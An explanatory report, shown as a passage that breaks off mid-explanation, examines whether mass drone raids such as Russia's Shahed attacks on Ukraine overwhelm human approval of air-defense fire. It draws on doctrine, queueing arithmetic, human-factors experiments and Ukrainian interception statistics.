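# Drone swarms, saturation attacks and human approval of air-defense fire

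## What is a saturation attack, and where does a human approve an interception?

A saturation attack sends more targets at an air defense than it can detect, decide on or engage in the time available. The Shahed, a propeller-driven one-way attack drone, which explodes when it reaches its target, has made such attacks common. Iran designed it, and Russia now builds its own version, the Geran. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, while a missile of similar range can cost more than $1 million.

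Many officials and engineers believe that machines must be free to fire without a person approving each target when hundreds of such drones attack at once. Others agree that the raids are growing but deny that machines therefore need this freedom. For instance, one person might approve a whole group of targets at once, or the defense might run out of missiles well before it runs out of time to decide.

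### The argument for automation

The case for letting machines fire has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Raids grow.
2. Decision windows shrink. (The decision window is the time between identifying a target and the last moment at which firing can still stop it.)
3. Every human decision takes time.
4. Targets on which nobody has decided get through.
5. Approval of each target therefore has to go.

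Russian strikes on Ukraine have become larger and more frequent, according to counts by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* puts the average Russian wave at about 100 drones and missiles in 2022 and nearly 300 in 2025. Over the same years, the gap between major strikes shrank from about a month to as little as two days. By October 2025, Russia was launching 5,300 Shahed-type drones a month, up from 1,900, and nearly 20 percent of them were hitting something, according to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*.

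The second premise depends on speed, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let D be the distance from the defended site at which a crew identifies a drone, r the distance by which it must have destroyed the drone, v the drone's speed and t the interceptor's flight time. The decision window W is then

W = (D − r) / v − t

Suppose the crew identifies the drone 20 miles out, has to destroy it by 2 miles out, and fires an interceptor that needs one minute to arrive. The crew then has about 6.2 minutes before it must fire if the drone is flying at 150 miles per hour, and 2.6 minutes at 300. Doubling the speed cuts the window by more than half because the interceptor's flight time stays the same. The distances are invented, but CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* gives 300 miles per hour for the jet-powered Geran-3, twice the top speed of the propeller model. Russia has since reorganized production around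 two newer jet models. The time pressure is much weaker with the slow drones that made up the early raids.

Nobody disputes the third premise as stated, but its relevance to a given raid depends on how many targets a crew can approve in time. If k operators each need s seconds per target and have a window of W seconds, they can approve at most kW/s targets. A raid exceeds this limit only if more than that many drones reach the same crew within the same window. Three hundred drones spread across a country and over a night may never do so.

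The fourth premise has exceptions, such as a jammer that blocks satellite navigation for every drone in its area without a separate decision for each. CSIS cites a Ukrainian Air Force official's claim that electronic warfare neutralizes nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on two more that its supporters rarely state. One is that humans can only approve targets one at a time, and the other is that defenders reach the limit on human decisions before any other limit.

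Some analysts stop short of the full conclusion. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, expect American forces to need AI-enabled battle management against large Chinese salvos. Their stated aim is to speed up the whole sequence from detection to firing. Software could do much of that while leaving the final decision to a person.

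### One interception, step by step

To stop a single Geran flying toward a power station, defenders first have to detect it. Pettyjohn and Campbell say this is often the hardest part, because existing air-defense radars were optimized for fast, high-flying jets. Microphones, cameras and antennas that pick up radio signals fill some of the gaps. Machines do nearly all of this work, although under the U.S. Army's counter-drone manual (2023), units also post "air guards" to search the sky by eye.

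One radar return is not yet a target. Someone or something has to join successive returns into a track, a digital record of one object and its movement. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the 2017 edition of their manual *Countering Air and Missile Threats*, leave this to either a machine process or a human operator. (They issued a newer edition in April 2023, as the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records.)

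Identification comes next, and this is where human judgment starts to matter. Positive identification relies on the object's shape, its emissions, or its answer to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Procedural identification relies on where the object is and how it behaves, such as whether it keeps to a corridor and altitude that commanders have reserved for friendly traffic. Drones make both harder. The U.S. Army warns that many friendly drones carry no IFF, and both sides may fly the same model. A computer can label the clear cases, but the Joint Chiefs want crews to resolve any remaining ambiguity before they fire, as far as time allows.

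The U.S. Army calls the next step "decide" and splits it into two decisions, whether to engage and by what means. Deciding whether to engage is authorization, which is the subject of the dispute over human approval. Deciding the means is weapon assignment, a matching problem that software can handle well.

After a person authorizes fire, many interceptors use terminal homing to steer themselves onto the target during the last part of their flight. A person can sometimes still stop them after launch. Under the Joint Chiefs' "cease fire" order, a crew stops firing at a target but may let missiles already in the air continue toward it. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop those missiles if the system allows it.

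Finally, the crew assesses the result and, if the drone is still flying, decides again whether to engage. Firing one interceptor, looking, and firing again only if necessary saves ammunition, but a fast target may not leave enough time for this. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, everything from detection to assessment usually happens within a few minutes.

### Who may order fire

The right to authorize fire is called engagement authority. In the American system it begins with the commander of the joint force, who normally passes it to an area air defense commander. That officer can delegate it further, to a region, a sector, a battalion's fire direction center or a single fire unit. The level of delegation depends on the target. The Joint Chiefs give the lowest-level short-range units authority to fire on drones and cruise missiles, and normally keep authority to fire on enemy aircraft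 at sector level or higher. Defending the American homeland against long-range ballistic missiles is an exception to this delegation, because it needs direction from an authority delegated by the President.

Commanders also choose how closely to supervise. Under centralized control, a fire unit must ask permission to engage each track, which reduces the danger of shooting down friendly aircraft. Under decentralized control, the higher headquarters monitors and steps in only in exceptional cases, so units can fire as soon as a hostile target comes into range. The Joint Chiefs call a third mode "autonomous operations", a misleading name in this context because it describes a human crew that has lost contact with its headquarters and fights on under its last instructions. For drones, the U.S. Army says that delegating authority to lower levels speeds up the response but increases the risk of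 destroying friendly drones.

Authority to engage a drone can also depend on location. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that American base commanders could once engage a drone only inside the installation's fence line. Newer guidance removes that limit and treats unauthorized surveillance of a designated site as a threat in itself. The Pentagon deliberately left out very prescriptive criteria for engagement to give commanders discretion.

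On top of all this sits the weapons control status, an order that sets the conditions for firing. There are three:

- Weapons hold: units fire only in self-defense or on a specific order from higher authority.
- Weapons tight: units fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- Weapons free: units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

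Under "tight," a crew may fire on a drone only after identifying it as hostile, whereas under "free" it may fire on any drone not identified as friendly. A commander can declare a status for a particular area, period and kind of target, so a battery might be "free" against drones and "hold" against helicopters on the same night. Such an order authorizes fire in advance, by rule, on objects that nobody has yet seen.

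A control order does not determine who or what applies its rule. Usually a crew applies it, and a person is involved in each shot. But the Joint Chiefs note that some surface-to-air systems can detect and engage targets automatically when there are very many of them, and these systems work under the same control orders.

### Three forms of approval

Under per-target approval, a human decides separately whether to fire at each target, so forty drones require forty decisions. Under group approval, one human decision covers a stated set of targets, or every target that meets stated conditions in a stated area and time. Under supervised automatic engagement, the system selects targets and fires by itself unless the human supervising it intervenes, so the forty drones require no human decision to fire. But a veto also takes time, and a supervisor who cannot judge forty targets in the time available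 cannot be relied on to stop the system from firing at the one airliner among them.

Public debate uses different terms, which place the human in, on or out of the "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the Pentagon's version, which comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. With a human "in the loop", a weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", operators can monitor the weapon and halt it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

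The two vocabularies do not correspond exactly. Supervised automatic engagement is "on the loop". Per-target approval is "in the loop", but so is group approval when the operator marks forty particular tracks on a screen and approves them together. A promise to keep a human in the loop is therefore not a promise that a human will decide on each target. Approval by condition is harder to classify. For example, a commander might approve fire at anything low and slow that crosses a certain river before dawn. People are still selecting the targets if a crew checks each drone against that description. If a computer does the checking and then fires, the machine is selecting them, and the system is "on the loop" if someone can halt it and "out of the loop" if no one can.

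### What an attack can exhaust

Human decisions are one of four things that an attack can use up, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Sensors fail when there are too many objects or too little information to tell them apart. When Iran sent more than 100 drones toward Israel in June 2025, radar operators, fighter pilots and missile crews had to sort through what Scientific American described as a moving cloud of identical blips. Russia adds decoys to its raids to make this sorting harder.

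A saturation attack can overwhelm a crew that has good tracks and loaded launchers by leaving it too little time to decide what to shoot. Hollenbeck's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* describes Shahed drones as a way to force command centers to choose where to use their more capable missiles, such as the Patriot. Those choices are hard, and therefore slow, because a missile fired at a drone can't be used against a ballistic missile that may follow.

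Launchers and crews are a separate limit. A launcher holds a fixed number of ready rounds, and those stored in a distant depot can't be used while it reloads. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, gives a small-scale example. Arena, a Russian system that shoots down projectiles approaching an armored vehicle, would soon run out of ammunition if dozens of drones attacked, even if it found a new target after every volley. Repeated raids also force a defender to disperse its batteries, according to CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion*, so fewer of them can reach any one raid. Crews also tire, and the Joint Chiefs warn that they cannot stay at high alert indefinitely.

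An attacker can deplete a defender's stock of interceptors without saturating its defenses. Pettyjohn and Campbell point to the militia and Houthi attacks on American forces that began in October 2023. The first attacks involved only one or two drones or missiles at a time, and the defenders stopped most of them, but the campaign as a whole depleted American interceptor stocks. In June 2025 the United States sent its own troops in the Middle East a shipment of anti-drone rockets intended for Ukraine.

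Automatic firing relieves the second of these shortages. It might also help a little with the first if the same software sorts tracks faster. But it doesn't add launchers, and it could empty the magazines sooner if it fires at decoys that a person would have ignored.

### Why a mass raid is usually not a swarm

The drones in a swarm exchange data and coordinate their behavior. Experts who spoke to The Cipher Brief define a swarm as three or more drones that act autonomously and adjust to one another, as birds do in a flock. A mass raid is many drones or missiles sent together without coordinating among themselves, but newspapers and many analysts call any large drone raid a swarm.

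The Iranian drones of June 2025 each followed a route that their crews had loaded before launch, and could not change course in response to events. They arrived together because people had timed the launches. That is enough to saturate a defense, since a radar screen fills up just as fast whether or not the drones communicate with each other.

Russia's newer Gerans come closer to being a swarm. Since the summer of 2025 they have carried mesh radios, which let each drone relay signals for its neighbors. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes some of them flying in circles to pass signals to the rest of the group. But human pilots in Russia coordinate the drones, receiving video and sending commands over the network.

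Drones can also operate autonomously without needing to coordinate with each other. In June 2025, Ukraine trucked 117 quadcopters to the edges of Russian air bases and flew them at parked bombers. Pilots steered them remotely, but if a link failed, onboard software could recognize a bomber and finish the attack. The coordinated groups used in combat have been small so far. The Cipher Brief cites a report that Ukrainian units had used AI-coordinated groups of three to eight drones more than 100 times. RUSI finds no use of swarms at meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields and describes the current state of the art as one operator controlling many vehicles.

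The difference affects how humans approve interceptions. Drones that hold a preset course behave alike, so a commander can describe them in a rule with some confidence. Pettyjohn, speaking to The Cipher Brief, imagined a swarm in which some drones draw the defenders' fire and the rest then fly through the gap this opens. A rule written before such an attack could stop matching the drones' behavior partway through.

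## How many interceptions can one operator approve?

The number depends on how long each decision takes, how fast the targets fly and how close together they arrive. If the drones arrive at once, an operator who needs 15 seconds per target has time to approve twenty interceptions in a five-minute decision window. Faster drones might leave 1.8 minutes, which is enough for seven.

### A queue with a deadline

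Under per-target approval, targets queue for the operators' attention like customers at a counter. Let λ be the number of targets that arrive per second, s the average time in seconds that one decision takes, and c the number of operators. The load on the crew is then

ρ = λs / c

At a load of 1, work arrives exactly as fast as the crew can finish it. Above 1, a backlog grows for as long as the raid lasts. Each drone keeps flying while it awaits a decision, and the defense loses the chance to intercept it if waiting and deciding together take longer than the decision window.

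Suppose sixty drones arrive evenly over 10 minutes and each approval takes 15 seconds. A drone then arrives every 10 seconds, so one operator gets 15 seconds of work every 10 seconds, a load of 1.5, and falls steadily behind. Two operators who split the approvals each have a load of 0.75 and keep up.

The effect of falling behind depends on the drones' speed. If the crew must decide while a drone flies 15 kilometers, they have 5 minutes at 180 kilometers per hour, but only 108 seconds at 500 kilometers per hour, close to the speed of the jet-powered Geran-3. An operator who works alone and takes the drones in order of arrival falls another 5 seconds behind with each drone. At the slower speed, this operator still approves the first 58 interceptions in time and is late only for the last two. At the higher speed, approval comes too late for the twentieth drone and the forty behind it.

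The operator could cut the number of missed drones from 41 to 14 by skipping any drone whose window is about to close and starting on the next one. This habit is uncomfortable to teach because it means knowingly letting a drone go, but an operator who insists on clearing the backlog in order wastes every later decision.

If all sixty drones arrive at once, approving the interceptions takes a total of 900 seconds of operator time. Three operators can finish in the 5 minutes available against the slow drones, with no time to spare. Against the fast drones, each operator has 108 seconds, enough for only seven approvals, so the crew needs nine people.

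Bunching and speed therefore matter more than the total number of weapons. Three hundred drones and missiles, about the average Russian wave in 2025, would put a load of only 0.125 on a single operator if they arrived evenly over ten hours. An attacker who wants to overload the operator would do better to time sixty drones to reach one battery together than to add hundreds to a raid that lasts all night.

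Evenly spaced arrivals flatter the defense, because real targets come in clumps. In the standard textbook case, where targets arrive at random and decision times also vary at random (exponentially, in the jargon), two operators sharing one queue keep a target waiting for an average of

sρ² / (1 − ρ²)

before either of them starts on it. With 15-second decisions, that is about 19 seconds at a load of 0.75, 64 seconds at 0.9 and 139 seconds at 0.95. The last figure is longer than the fast drones' whole window, although the crew is nominally keeping up. A ten-minute raid is too short for the queue to settle at these averages, but waits do climb steeply well before the load reaches 1.

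Operators also perform worse when they are busy most of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were occupied more than 70 percent of the time. By that rule, the two operators in the example are already overloaded, and a prudent commander would add a third, which reduces the load to 0.5. The formula doesn't account for this effect because it treats s as fixed, but a hurried operator may decide faster and less carefully, or become confused and decide more slowly. It also assumes that operators can divide the targets without two of them working on the same drone.

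### Fan-out

Engineers who work on robots have a related question: how many machines can one person supervise? They call the number fan-out. The original formula needs two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Then

FO = NT / IT + 1

If each drone can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the operator can attend to four others while one flies alone, and so can handle five in all.

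This is an ideal case. It assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately and that two machines never need help at the same moment. Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding the time that machines spend waiting (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of one minute would reduce the number of drones one operator can handle from five to three. A drone can wait because the operator is busy with another or has not noticed that it needs help.

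Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of wait by having 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defenses. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest version displayed the schedule as a table of text, while the most automated armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone did one half-hour session with 7 unexpected changes of plan and another with 13.

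Unnoticed problems caused most of the delay, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds for the operator's own work on a problem. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions are more meaningful than the absolute times. One version recommended schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed their attention.

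When Cummings and Mitchell put these waits into the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by 36 percent for the version with the veto and by up to 67 percent for the others. Three people per version is far too few to trust the exact figures, but the drop for the veto version casts doubt on the idea that automation will remove the human limit. That version closely resembles supervised automatic engagement, and the people watching it still missed things, which matters because a supervisor can't veto an action they haven't noticed.

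Fan-out does not convert directly into a number of interceptions, because a supervisor returns to the same friendly drone repeatedly, while an incoming drone needs only one approval if the shot hits. Only the waiting term carries over, since time is lost while an incoming track goes unnoticed, just as it is when a friendly drone needs attention and the supervisor hasn't noticed.

Fan-out also varies widely with the task. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes research in which one operator could oversee a swarm of that size, provided the workload stayed manageable. *FleetScape* (2026) tested drone pilots inspecting buildings with fleets of 5, 10 and 15. They had to relaunch drones after charging, reroute them and sometimes fly one by hand. One person can supervise more machines when each needs less attention. Identifying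 an unknown aircraft takes a lot of attention, so the result with 100 cooperative robots is a poor guide to air defense.

### What experiments with people have found

Military researchers have studied one person controlling many weapons at once. Cummings, in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, describes tests of a simulated control station for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. The 42 U.S. Navy participants monitored groups of 8, 12 or 16 missiles and sent some to new targets when orders changed. As the number of missiles grew, workload rose and performance fell, with a significant drop at 16.

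The limit of sixteen has not held up well. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested the same three group sizes with 42 students at the University of Virginia and could not confirm the earlier estimates. Using students rather than sailors may explain some of the difference, but the number is still too uncertain to use for staffing an air-defense crew.

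Participants in the Navy tests also received questions through a chat window. Instructors told them repeatedly that answering these was their least important task, but many did so while urgent retargeting waited. Cummings classed participants as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after a retargeting alert, and found a moderate negative correlation (−0.29) between chattiness and overall performance. She did this analysis after the fact and treats it as exploratory. Messages could plausibly lengthen each decision an air-defense crew makes, even if the number of targets stays the same.

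Work on naval air defense comes closer to the job of approving fire, because the operator has to identify each contact. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2009) reports two Dutch experiments. In the first, 18 students had to classify and identify every aircraft and vessel within 38 nautical miles of a simulated warship, and destroy any that dived toward it. The easiest scenario had 9 tracks, 1 of which behaved in a hostile way. The middle scenario had 19 tracks, 7 of them hostile, and the hardest had 34, 16 of them hostile. Students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose significantly at each step. Because the total number of tracks and the number of hostile ones rose together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of more tracks from that of harder ones.

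The second experiment does provide evidence on hard targets. Four warfare officers of the Royal Netherlands Navy and four of their assistants worked through demanding scenarios of about 20 minutes each. Some scenarios involved conventional air and surface warfare, while others involved smuggling with a possible terrorist attack and contained a larger share of ambiguous tracks. With the ambiguous tracks, the participants left more contacts waiting for a first identification and reacted more slowly, which corresponds to a longer s in the queue.

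Yet the participants did not rate the smuggling scenarios as more work. De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept their workload comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk from everything else. One participant admitted that his rating should have been five, the maximum, for much of the time, because he had not finished identifying the contacts. So a crew that reports a manageable workload may be leaving tracks unexamined. Anyone checking whether per-target approval works in a raid should count the targets that nobody looked at, as well as ask the crew.

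The Dutch group's remedy was adaptive automation, in which software takes over some of the tracks when the operator falls behind. At the lowest level, the software only offers advice when asked. At the next, it points out where its picture differs from the operator's. Above that, it acts by itself but lets the operator veto, and at the highest level it acts without alerting anyone. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) reports a small test of the approach, with eight naval officers in a realistic command setting. Efficiency rose 60 percent overall and 65 percent in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects. The automation reduces the number of tracks that reach the operator but does not make the operator any faster at approving the rest.

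Software can also reduce an operator's workload by referring only some cases to them. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models a team of robots that share one operator, who becomes the bottleneck. Each robot decides whether to join the queue for help or to "balk", which means carrying on alone at the risk of failure. In an air-defense version, software would label the obvious drones itself and refer the doubtful ones to the operator. The risk is that the software wrongly treats a case as obvious.

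*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) tests how to divide classification decisions between a person and a machine. Participants used a decision tree to label contacts as hostile or non-hostile, at task loads of 6, 9, 12 and 15. For each load, the researchers estimated how often people correctly labeled hostile contacts and how often they labeled harmless ones as hostile. In air defense, missing a hostile contact lets a drone through, and a false alarm may lead to shooting down a friendly aircraft. The first experiment had 18 valid participants. A second, with 14, compared two policies for referring contacts to the human.

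This study seems to be the closest public research has come to counting approvals under pressure, and it measures the right things. But the researchers excluded anyone who completed less than 55 percent of the tasks. Although this is a reasonable way to remove participants who were not trying, it may also have removed some who were overwhelmed, and their results are the most relevant to a study of saturation.

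In the newest experiment, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how changes in the number of drones affect mental workload. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* reports two online studies in which participants watched seven-second clips of colored drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and afterward participants had to name its color and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. The first study had 16 participants and used 4 to 20 drones, in steps of two. The second had 18 participants and used 8 to 24, with jumps of up to 16.

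After a small increase in the number of drones, people tended to report the same workload as when the number had stayed constant, or slightly less. After a small decrease, they tended to report the same or more, as if the effort of handling the larger group had not yet worn off. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. When the number changed by eight drones, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases, while the differences in reported workload disappeared.

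Hunt and colleagues conclude that a large change "shocks" people into a mental reset. That interpretation needs some caution because they had hypothesized that larger jumps would push workload further from the baseline, and the opposite happened. The drop in accuracy is more relevant to a mass raid, in which a screen can quickly go from a few tracks to dozens. Still, spotting a vanished dot is very different from authorizing a missile launch. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most such monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

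No public experiment appears to have counted how many interceptions an operator can correctly approve during a salvo, though the armed forces could run one. Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* describes a Pentagon demonstration in which up to 50 drones of different types attacked eight counter-drone systems at once, from different directions and at different speeds. To measure how many interceptions an operator can approve, the organizers of such a trial would need to record when each track appeared, when a person approved fire on it and whether that person was right. Until someone publishes such data, any claimed limit, such as ten or twenty targets, is a guess based on related tasks.

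### What happens when approval comes late

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed approval in a computer simulation of a stretch of coast with two defending drones and one ground vehicle. A single small intruder flew in from the sea at 6 meters per second. Radar and a radio-frequency sensor both had to detect something, and then a camera had to confirm it. A confirmation stayed valid for 10 seconds, and fresh sightings renewed it. The system would send a drone to intercept only if a supervisor's authorization was in force while the confirmation was still valid.

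Borghoff and colleagues delayed the authorization by 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds after the first confirmation and ran each case 20 times. The system released the interceptor in every run with a delay of up to 10 seconds, but in none of the runs with a 20-second delay.

It would be easy to read this as a finding that commanders have somewhere between 10 and 20 seconds to decide. The cutoff actually comes from where the camera was pointing. The camera was fixed, and the intruder took about 8.5 seconds to cross its field of view. The last confirmation then lasted another 10 seconds, so the threat remained valid for about 18.5 seconds in total. In this setup, roughly,

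longest workable delay = time in the camera's view + lifetime of a confirmation

The limit depends on the setup. If the intruder had flown twice as fast along the same path, it would have been in view for about 4 seconds and the limit would have been about 14 seconds. If confirmations had lasted 15 seconds instead of 10, the limit would have been about 23.5 seconds and the 20-second delay would have worked. A steerable camera could have followed the intruder and kept the confirmation fresh. When Borghoff and colleagues sent the intruder in from the far east or the rear, the camera never saw it, so the system could not launch an interceptor however quickly the supervisor answered.

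Even with instant authorization, about 12 seconds passed between the first detection and the order to intercept. The intruder spent almost all of that time flying into range of one sensor after another. Moving the camera would therefore save more time here than removing human approval.

The supervisor in these runs was a script that waited for a set time and then answered, so the results don't show how fast people decide. There was also only one intruder, so no queue could form. The simulation does show a deadline that the simple queue leaves out. A decision can come too late because the evidence has expired, even if the drone is still far away. Borghoff and colleagues suggest that designers consider the expected decision time when they set how long evidence stays valid. A longer period gives the human more time to decide, but the decision then rests on older information.

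### Clicking and checking

The 15 seconds in the worked example include both noticing an alert and pressing a button, and checking that the object really is a hostile drone. In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) of Belgium's Royal Military Academy propose measuring these separately, as time-to-acknowledge and time-to-verification. They draw on trials of counter-drone systems from several manufacturers, and write that in many high-risk cases operators may have only a few tens of seconds to detect, classify, escalate and respond.

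Careful checks require many more operators than bare clicks. For the same invented raid of sixty drones, the table gives the number of operators needed to approve every interception in time, assuming 5 seconds for a bare click and 60 seconds for a careful check.

| Time per approval | Drones arrive evenly over 10 minutes | All arrive at once, 5-minute window | All arrive at once, 1.8-minute window |
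|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 15 seconds | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 60 seconds | 6 | 12 | 60 |

Three people can handle even the worst case if approval means a click, but a full check would require sixty people, one for every drone, which makes per-target approval hopeless. People who disagree about whether a human can keep up may be picturing different rows of this table. A five-second click could technically satisfy a rule that a human must approve each shot, but the human would add very little judgment.

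Better equipment can make checking faster. Doroftei and colleagues found that operators saved time when selecting a track automatically pointed a camera at it, and when the latest image, the track's recent history and any radio identification appeared together. Automation can also slow checking. If a classifier labels an object hostile without showing why, an operator who does not trust it may take longer to check the object than they would have without the label.

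Laboratory tasks mostly leave out conditions that make checking slower in practice, such as fatigue and voice traffic. The sessions of Cummings and Mitchell lasted half an hour and the Dutch officers' scenarios about 20 minutes, whereas a naval watch lasts eight hours. Frequent false alarms tire operators further and make them worse at telling real threats from harmless objects, according to Doroftei and colleagues. In the Tomahawk tests, typed messages alone distracted many participants, who did not also have several people talking to them over a radio.

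Faulty data may be the hardest of these problems. Sensor readings conflict in fog, rain and electronic interference, and the operator has to work out which to believe. An enemy can also feed the sensors false information. In another part of their simulation, Borghoff and colleagues injected forged radar, radio and camera reports of a nonexistent intruder. The system confirmed the intruder as a threat in all twenty runs. The scripted supervisor was set to approve in ten runs and refuse in the other ten, and only the refusals kept the interceptor on the ground. A real supervisor given the same reports would have needed an independent way to find out that they were false, and time to use it.

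Other things the experiments left out would help a real crew. A trained crew knows its equipment far better than a student with two hours of practice, and its members can divide the work, whereas most of these experiments tested one person alone at a screen. In the second Dutch experiment, the warfare officers seemed to leave easy contacts for an assistant who was not there.

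## How does Ukraine's network of sensors and gun crews handle mass raids?

Ukraine divides the defense against a raid among many small crews, so no single operator has to approve hundreds of interceptions. Thousands of microphones, together with radars, feed a shared picture of the sky, and each crew shoots at the drones that cross its own sector. The crews, which Ukraine calls mobile fire groups, ride in pickup trucks and carry machine guns, light cannon or portable missiles. They suited the slow, low-flying drones of the early raids, but many of today's drones fly too high for their guns or pass them within seconds.

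### How big the raids are

Ukraine first shot down a Shahed on September 13, 2022. The drones mostly arrived in pairs then, a few seconds apart, according to *Combined Arms Units to Combat Iranian-Made Strike UAVs "Shahed-136"* (Taran, Kotlyarenko et al., 2023), guidelines for Ukrainian ground units.

By 2025 Russia was launching thousands of Shahed-type drones a month. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) puts that year's total at 54,538, including decoys. The monthly total peaked in July and averaged about 5,100 for the rest of the year. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives an official count of Shaheds alone for October 2026. The newsletter Owl Insight compiled the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports of night attacks for November in *Ukrainian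 Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026).

| Month | Drones launched | Share stopped | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2,629 | 97% | Anokhin, with decoys |
| July 2025 | 6,297 | 89% | Anokhin, with decoys |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 83% | Anokhin, with decoys |
| October 2026 | 6,473 | 75% | Armed Forces of Ukraine, Shaheds only |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82% | Owl Insight, with decoys, nights only |

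The largest overnight raid of November 2026 involved 707 drones, and the largest of December 2025 involved 653. *Ukrainian mobile firing groups hunt for Russian Shaheds with guns* (Kulish, 2025) reports up to 800 drones on the heaviest nights of 2025.

Decoys make the defense look better than it is, because shooting one down counts as a success. By Anokhin's count, they made up about 40 percent of launches in the last quarter of 2025, although some carry small warheads or cameras. The share seems to have been similar or a little lower a year later. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 interceptions of Shaheds and the cheaper Gerbera and Parodiya drones, many of which serve as decoys. According to the armed forces, 4,859 of these were Shaheds, so almost a third were the other two types.

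In October 2025, 989 drones hit something, which was 19 percent of all launches but 32 percent once decoys are excluded. In October 2026 the defense failed to destroy 25 percent of the Shaheds. That rate is better, but Russia launched about twice as many, so roughly 1,600 got past the defense. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figure counts hits, while some of the drones that weren't destroyed in 2026 may have crashed in fields. Nearly all of these figures also come from the Ukrainian military, which has reasons to report high interception rates.

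### Did the biggest raids overwhelm the defense?

In December 2025, a smaller share of Russian drones than average got through on the biggest nights. One would expect the reverse if a shortage of human decisions explained most of the losses. On the night of December 26, Russia launched 519 drones and 25 hit, or under 5 percent. Four nights earlier, 39 of 635 hit, or about 6 percent. The average for the month was 17 percent, and Anokhin found that attacks with only 100 to 200 drones a day had sometimes reached 40 or 50 percent.

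The extra decoys in big raids are only part of the explanation. Among attack drones alone, the hit rates on those two December nights were still 8 and 10 percent, compared with 29 percent for the month.

Geography probably matters more. Many of the successful attacks struck cities near the front or the Russian border, where the flight is short. A drone heading deep into Ukraine passes one crew after another. If each crew has a probability p of stopping it, and it passes n crews, the chance that somebody stops it is

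1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each crew had a hypothetical 20 percent chance of stopping a given drone, five crews would stop 67 percent of the drones and ten would stop 89 percent. A border city may have room for only one or two attempts to stop each drone.

The big raids may still have succeeded. They usually include missiles, and Anokhin thinks the drones are mainly meant to exhaust the air defenses so that the much more expensive missiles get through. The drones' hit rate would not reflect the damage done by those missiles.

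### How microphones track a drone

A Shahed's engine sounds like a lawnmower and can be heard from far away. Two Ukrainian engineers in a garage built a sensor for it by fixing a phone and a microphone to a pole about six feet tall, according to an American general in Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). Their network, Sky Fortress, had about 9,500 of these sensors by July 2024. The general had earlier put the number at 6,000, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine Using Thousands Of Networked Microphones To Track Russian Drones*. UNITED24 Media has since reported 14,000 sensors at $400 to $1,000 each, which would put the cost of the whole network at $14 million at most.

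The phones send their data to a central system that calculates the drone's path (Shevko, 2025, *Ukraine builds low-cost Sky Fortress to detect Russian Shahed drones*). One microphone can show only that a drone is nearby, so the system has to combine data from several. There are two standard ways to do this.

The simpler way to locate a drone by sound is to take bearings. A cluster of microphones on one mast can measure the direction a sound comes from, and the drone is where the bearings from two masts cross.

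Arrival times work with single microphones. Sound travels at about 340 meters per second. If pole A picks up a particular stretch of engine noise Δt seconds before pole B, the distances from the drone to the two poles differ by

d(B) − d(A) = 340 × Δt

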